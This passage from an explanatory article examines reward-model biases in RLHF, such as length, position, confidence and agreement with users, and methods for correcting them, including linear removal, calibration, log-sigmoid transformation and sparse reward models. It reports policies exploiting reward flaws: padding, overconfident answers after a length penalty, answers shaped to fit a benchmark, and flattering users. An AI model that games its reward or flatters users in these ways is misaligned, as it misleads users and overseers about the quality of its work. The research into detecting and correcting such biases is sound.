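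A further test by Fein and colleagues suggests why. They trained a linear classifier to tell from the final vector whether the reward model was agreeing with a right or a wrong suggestion. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, was only 0.49 to 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing. The two kinds of agreement overlap in the vector, so subtracting one also subtracts the other. A classifier that separated long answers from short ones reached an AUC of at least 0.996 in the four newer models, and removing one direction brought it close to guessing in AllenAI-Llama-8B.

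Fein and colleagues also class a preference for the style of particular language models as resistant to correction, but their evidence for this is weaker. The style classifier initially scored 0.66 to 0.85, and removing one direction lowered its score to about 0.54 in four of the five reward models. Uncertainty showed a similar fall, yet they class uncertainty as easy to correct.

To check whether the corrections did damage elsewhere, they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, which covers safety, reasoning and chat. Average accuracy was 70.1% before any correction, 70.1% after the uncertainty correction, and 69.3% after the length correction, the position correction, or all corrections together. Their statistical test rules out a loss of more than 5 points, which is a generous margin because only about 5 points separate the top five models on the leaderboard. The largest losses from the length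 correction were about 2 points, in DeBERTa and AllenAI-Llama-8B.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the reward's scale, which corrections can change. Combining the corrections reduced Skywork-Qwen-8B's average reward gap between chosen and rejected responses from 10.68 to 5.52. Halving every gap has the same effect on a policy as doubling β, the penalty for drifting from the reference model. A policy trained on the corrected reward might therefore show less bias simply because it has changed less. To rule this out, the engineer can rescale the corrected reward or compare policies that have drifted equally far.

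### Limiting what a policy gains from high scores

Three operations change the scale of a reward. Centring subtracts a reference score from each response's score. On its own, this does not change the optimal policy if every response to a prompt has the same reference score. Clipping replaces any score beyond a limit with the limit, so with a cap of 3, scores of 5 and 50 both count as 3. This removes the incentive to exploit extreme scores, but also any incentive to improve beyond the cap. Bounded transformations, such as the logistic function σ, flatten high scores gradually.

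*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) combines centring with the logarithm of σ. Let u = r(x, y) − r_ref(x) be the score of response y minus a reference score for the same prompt. If the reference is the score of some actual response, the Bradley–Terry model gives σ(u) as the probability that a person prefers y to it. Call a response good if it wins this comparison. A natural aim is to sample from the reference model but keep only good responses, which gives each response a probability proportional to

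π_ref(y|x) σ(u)

The optimal policy for a reward R is proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(R/β). With β = 1, the two match when R is

log σ(u) = −log(1 + exp(−u))

The slope of this function is 1 − σ(u), the probability that the response is not yet good. It is close to 1 for very poor responses and close to 0 for very good ones. The table shows the gain from raising u by 2 at different points:

| Change in u | Raw score | Clipped at −3 and 3 | σ(u) | log σ(u) |
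|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 to −4 | 2 | 0 | 0.016 | 1.984 |
| −2 to 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.381 | 1.434 |
| 2 to 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.101 | 0.109 |
| 8 to 10 | 2 | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

The log-sigmoid has an upper limit of 0 but no lower limit. Raising a reward from −2 to 0 increases the transformed reward 13 times as much as raising it from 2 to 4. One network answers every prompt, so this shifts training towards prompts where its responses are still poor. Clipping and σ flatten the low end as well as the high end, which leaves little incentive to improve a very bad response.

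The upper limit restricts how far a faulty high score can mislead a policy. A high enough raw score can outweigh any improbability under the reference model. With the log-sigmoid, a response can gain at most log 2, or 0.693, over one at the reference score. With β = 0.1, that multiplies its relative probability by at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so no score could make up for a response being a million times less likely under the reference model. With β = 0.05, the limit is 2²⁰, just over a million, which leaves little protection.

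The choice of reference also matters. If the reference is far below the policy's usual responses, the function is almost flat across them and provides little training signal. If it is far above them, the function is almost a straight line and has little limiting effect.

Fein and colleagues object that transformations such as bounded shaping, from 2025, affect all responses alike and so can't remove a particular bias. A single increasing transformation keeps the ranking of responses, so a reward model that scored a padded answer above a concise one will still do so. Since best-of-n selection depends only on the ranking, the transformation can help only when someone trains a policy.

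### Requiring a response to meet every criterion

The ranking can change when a developer adds several transformed scores. Suppose one reward model measures helpfulness and another harmlessness. Response A is 6 above the reference for helpfulness and 3 below it for harmlessness, while response B is 1 above on both:

| Response | Sum of raw scores | Sum of log-sigmoids | Product of probabilities |
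|---|---|---|---|
| A (6, −3) | 3 | −3.05 | 0.047 |
| B (1, 1) | 2 | −0.63 | 0.534 |

The raw sum favours A because its great helpfulness compensates for its harm, but the transformed sum favours B. The transformed sum is the logarithm of the product σ(u₁)σ(u₂). If the two judgements are independent once the response is fixed, this product is the probability that the response is good on both criteria. A's product could not exceed 0.047, its probability of being good on harmlessness, even if A were perfectly helpful.

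*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* reports substantial improvements over untransformed rewards in RLHF experiments on models meant to be both helpful and harmless. But the interpretation depends on scores that work as probabilities. If label noise has halved one reward model's score differences, a serious failure on that criterion will count for too little. Independence may also fail when the reward models share a bias, such as higher scores for confident wording, and the sum then counts the same fault twice.

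### Building resistance into the reward model

A developer can also try to prevent biases while training the reward model. Duan and colleagues replace the usual final layer, which can add or subtract thousands of internal features, with a sum of non-negative factors:

r(x, y) = Σₖ θₖφₖ

The number θₖ is how strongly factor k is present in this response, and φₖ is the factor's weight for all responses. Neither can be negative. The network outputs a probability distribution for each θₖ, rather than a single value, to allow for ambiguous preferences. Training optimises the network to predict people's choices, with a penalty for moving these distributions away from priors that favour values near zero. If a factor explains only a few odd comparisons, the penalty outweighs the improvement in prediction, so the factor's weight shrinks towards zero.

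With a small Gemma model and 40,000 comparisons, this design reduced the correlation between length and score from 0.488 to 0.123 on pairs in which the worse response was deliberately longer and better formatted. The researchers had not specified length as a bias. When they corrupted up to 40% of the training labels, the design outperformed the standard model by up to 16.7 points. The benefit was much smaller for an already strong eight-billion-parameter reward model, whose RewardBench score rose from 93.1 to 93.6.

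Sparsity alone does not distinguish quality from a shortcut. If longer answers win most of the training comparisons, length alone explains many choices, so we should expect a sparse model to keep it. The experiments show that the method reduced length bias in this case, but it may not do so with other data.

Duan and colleagues also trained policies with PPO and tested them on eight benchmarks. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they report that average accuracy rose from 62.83 to 74.98. But the eight scores listed for the original model average 67.5, so the gain is about 7.5 points rather than the reported 12. More than half of that gain comes from TriviaQA, where accuracy rose from 33% to 72%. Training on 20,000 general instructions is unlikely to have taught the model that many facts, so it may have learned to give answers in the form the test expects. For the second model, recalculating the average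 reduces the reported gain from 6.6 points to 0.2, and four of the five rival methods did better.

Two experts also compared the trained Llama model with the original on 50 prompts. They preferred the trained one 51% of the time and the original 31%, with 18% ties. This is evidence that training helped, but the comparison didn't include a policy trained on an ordinary reward model, which might have done equally well.

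### Whether a corrected reward selects better answers

A correction can pass every test on existing responses but fail when optimization produces new ones. Best-of-n selection is a mild form of optimization because it can make a response at most n times as likely as it was under the reference model, while reinforcement learning has no such limit.

Fein and colleagues let the original and corrected reward models choose among 64 responses from a small Llama model, on 512 AlpacaEval prompts and 807 mathematics problems from GSM8K. They compared their own linear correction with Huang and colleagues' calibration. The figures are averages over five reward models, and the correlations between length and score ignore the sign:

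| Measure | No correction | Calibration | Linear correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, correlation within each prompt | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| AlpacaEval, win rate against uncorrected choices, adjusted for length | 50% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| GSM8K, correlation within each prompt | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| GSM8K, accuracy of chosen answers | 62.1% | 61.2% | 62.8% |

Calibration succeeded on its own measure, reducing the correlation between reward and length across all AlpacaEval prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. But the reward model is used to compare answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the length bias reversed more often than it disappeared. The four newer models all ended up favouring shorter answers on AlpacaEval and longer ones on GSM8K, and pooling different prompts could cause both errors.

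The linear correction did better, but its benefit was small and uneven. On GSM8K, accuracy rose by 3.6 points for the old DeBERTa model and changed by no more than 0.2 for any other model. On AlpacaEval, AllenAI-Llama-8B's choices became worse, winning only 46% of comparisons. The team designed one of the two methods it compared.

Huang and colleagues went further and trained policies. A language model wrote five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts, the reward model picked the best and worst, and DPO trained the language model on those pairs. Calibrating the scores before picking the pairs raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by about 9.5 points for Llama 3 8B and 7 points for Gemma 2 9B. It also reduced the damage to other abilities. Training on one uncorrected reward had lowered Gemma's average on eight benchmarks from 63.7 to 55.3. However, the reward model scored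 only responses that the starting model had already written, so the policies had no chance to find new ways of exploiting the corrected scores.

### When removing one bias strengthens another

For a test with reinforcement learning, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the scores of Skywork-Llama-8B. They used GRPO, an algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt, and subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens. They ran the training four times for each of three values of λ:

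| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty made answers shorter, as intended. It also made them more confident and less accurate, although accuracy on the multiple-choice MMLU test stayed the same. Training without the penalty had left confidence and accuracy at their original levels.

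Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. This reward model already scored hedged answers lower, so dropping the hedges both shortens the answer and raises its score. The experiment doesn't establish that overconfidence caused the loss of accuracy, since shorter answers may also leave less room for working out the facts. The penalty also wasn't a careful correction of a measured bias. Fein and colleagues had found that this same reward model undervalued long correct answers to mathematics problems, so penalising length may have made that error worse. The result is strong evidence against penalising length without checking what else changes, but the experiment did not test calibration or linear removal under reinforcement learning.

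A link between two biases doesn't always lead to substitution. In 14,375 responses to people describing a personal conflict, eight language models wrote about 125 fewer characters when they took the person's side. The length penalty in the GRPO runs did not significantly change the tendency to give in to users, even though this link suggests that penalizing length could encourage flattery.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can reliably tell a successful correction from substitution, even if the true quality of every response in the set is known. A small example illustrates the reason. Suppose a benchmark contains these three responses to a prompt:

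| Response | True quality | Score before correction | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padded and wrong | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Long and correct | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Short, confident and wrong | 0 | 3 | 3 |

One language model writes only the first two kinds of response. Choosing its highest-scoring response gives the wrong answer before the correction and the right one afterwards. Another model writes only the last two kinds, and the correction replaces its right answer with a wrong one. The benchmark results are the same in both cases because they don't depend on which model the developer will train. The Mirage reward had a similar weakness, a fault in a place the examined transitions seldom reached.

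The theorem proves that such cases exist but does not show that they are common. But Lamparth and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy. They also reviewed 30 published methods for reducing bias. Five had lowered true quality in at least one setting. Another twelve were reported to improve policy results, but too few other features were measured to rule out substitution. For the remaining thirteen, the quality of a policy's responses was not measured.

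A correction may lower quality because it is too strong, which an engineer can fix by subtracting less. It may also do so because the feature it targets sometimes contributes to quality, as length does when a question needs a long answer. In that case, no single strength is right for every response, because the correction removes deserved reward along with the bias.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend a trial before full training. The developer uses the original and corrected rewards for best-of-n selection or a short run of reinforcement learning, starting from at least two different language models. She then compares the responses' quality, length, confidence and agreement with users. The trial requires some of the training and evaluation that inspection was supposed to avoid, and it still needs a measure of quality that doesn't come from the reward model. She can check the facts in answers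 to trivia questions, but for open-ended advice she has to ask people again, and their judgements may contain the bias she was trying to remove.
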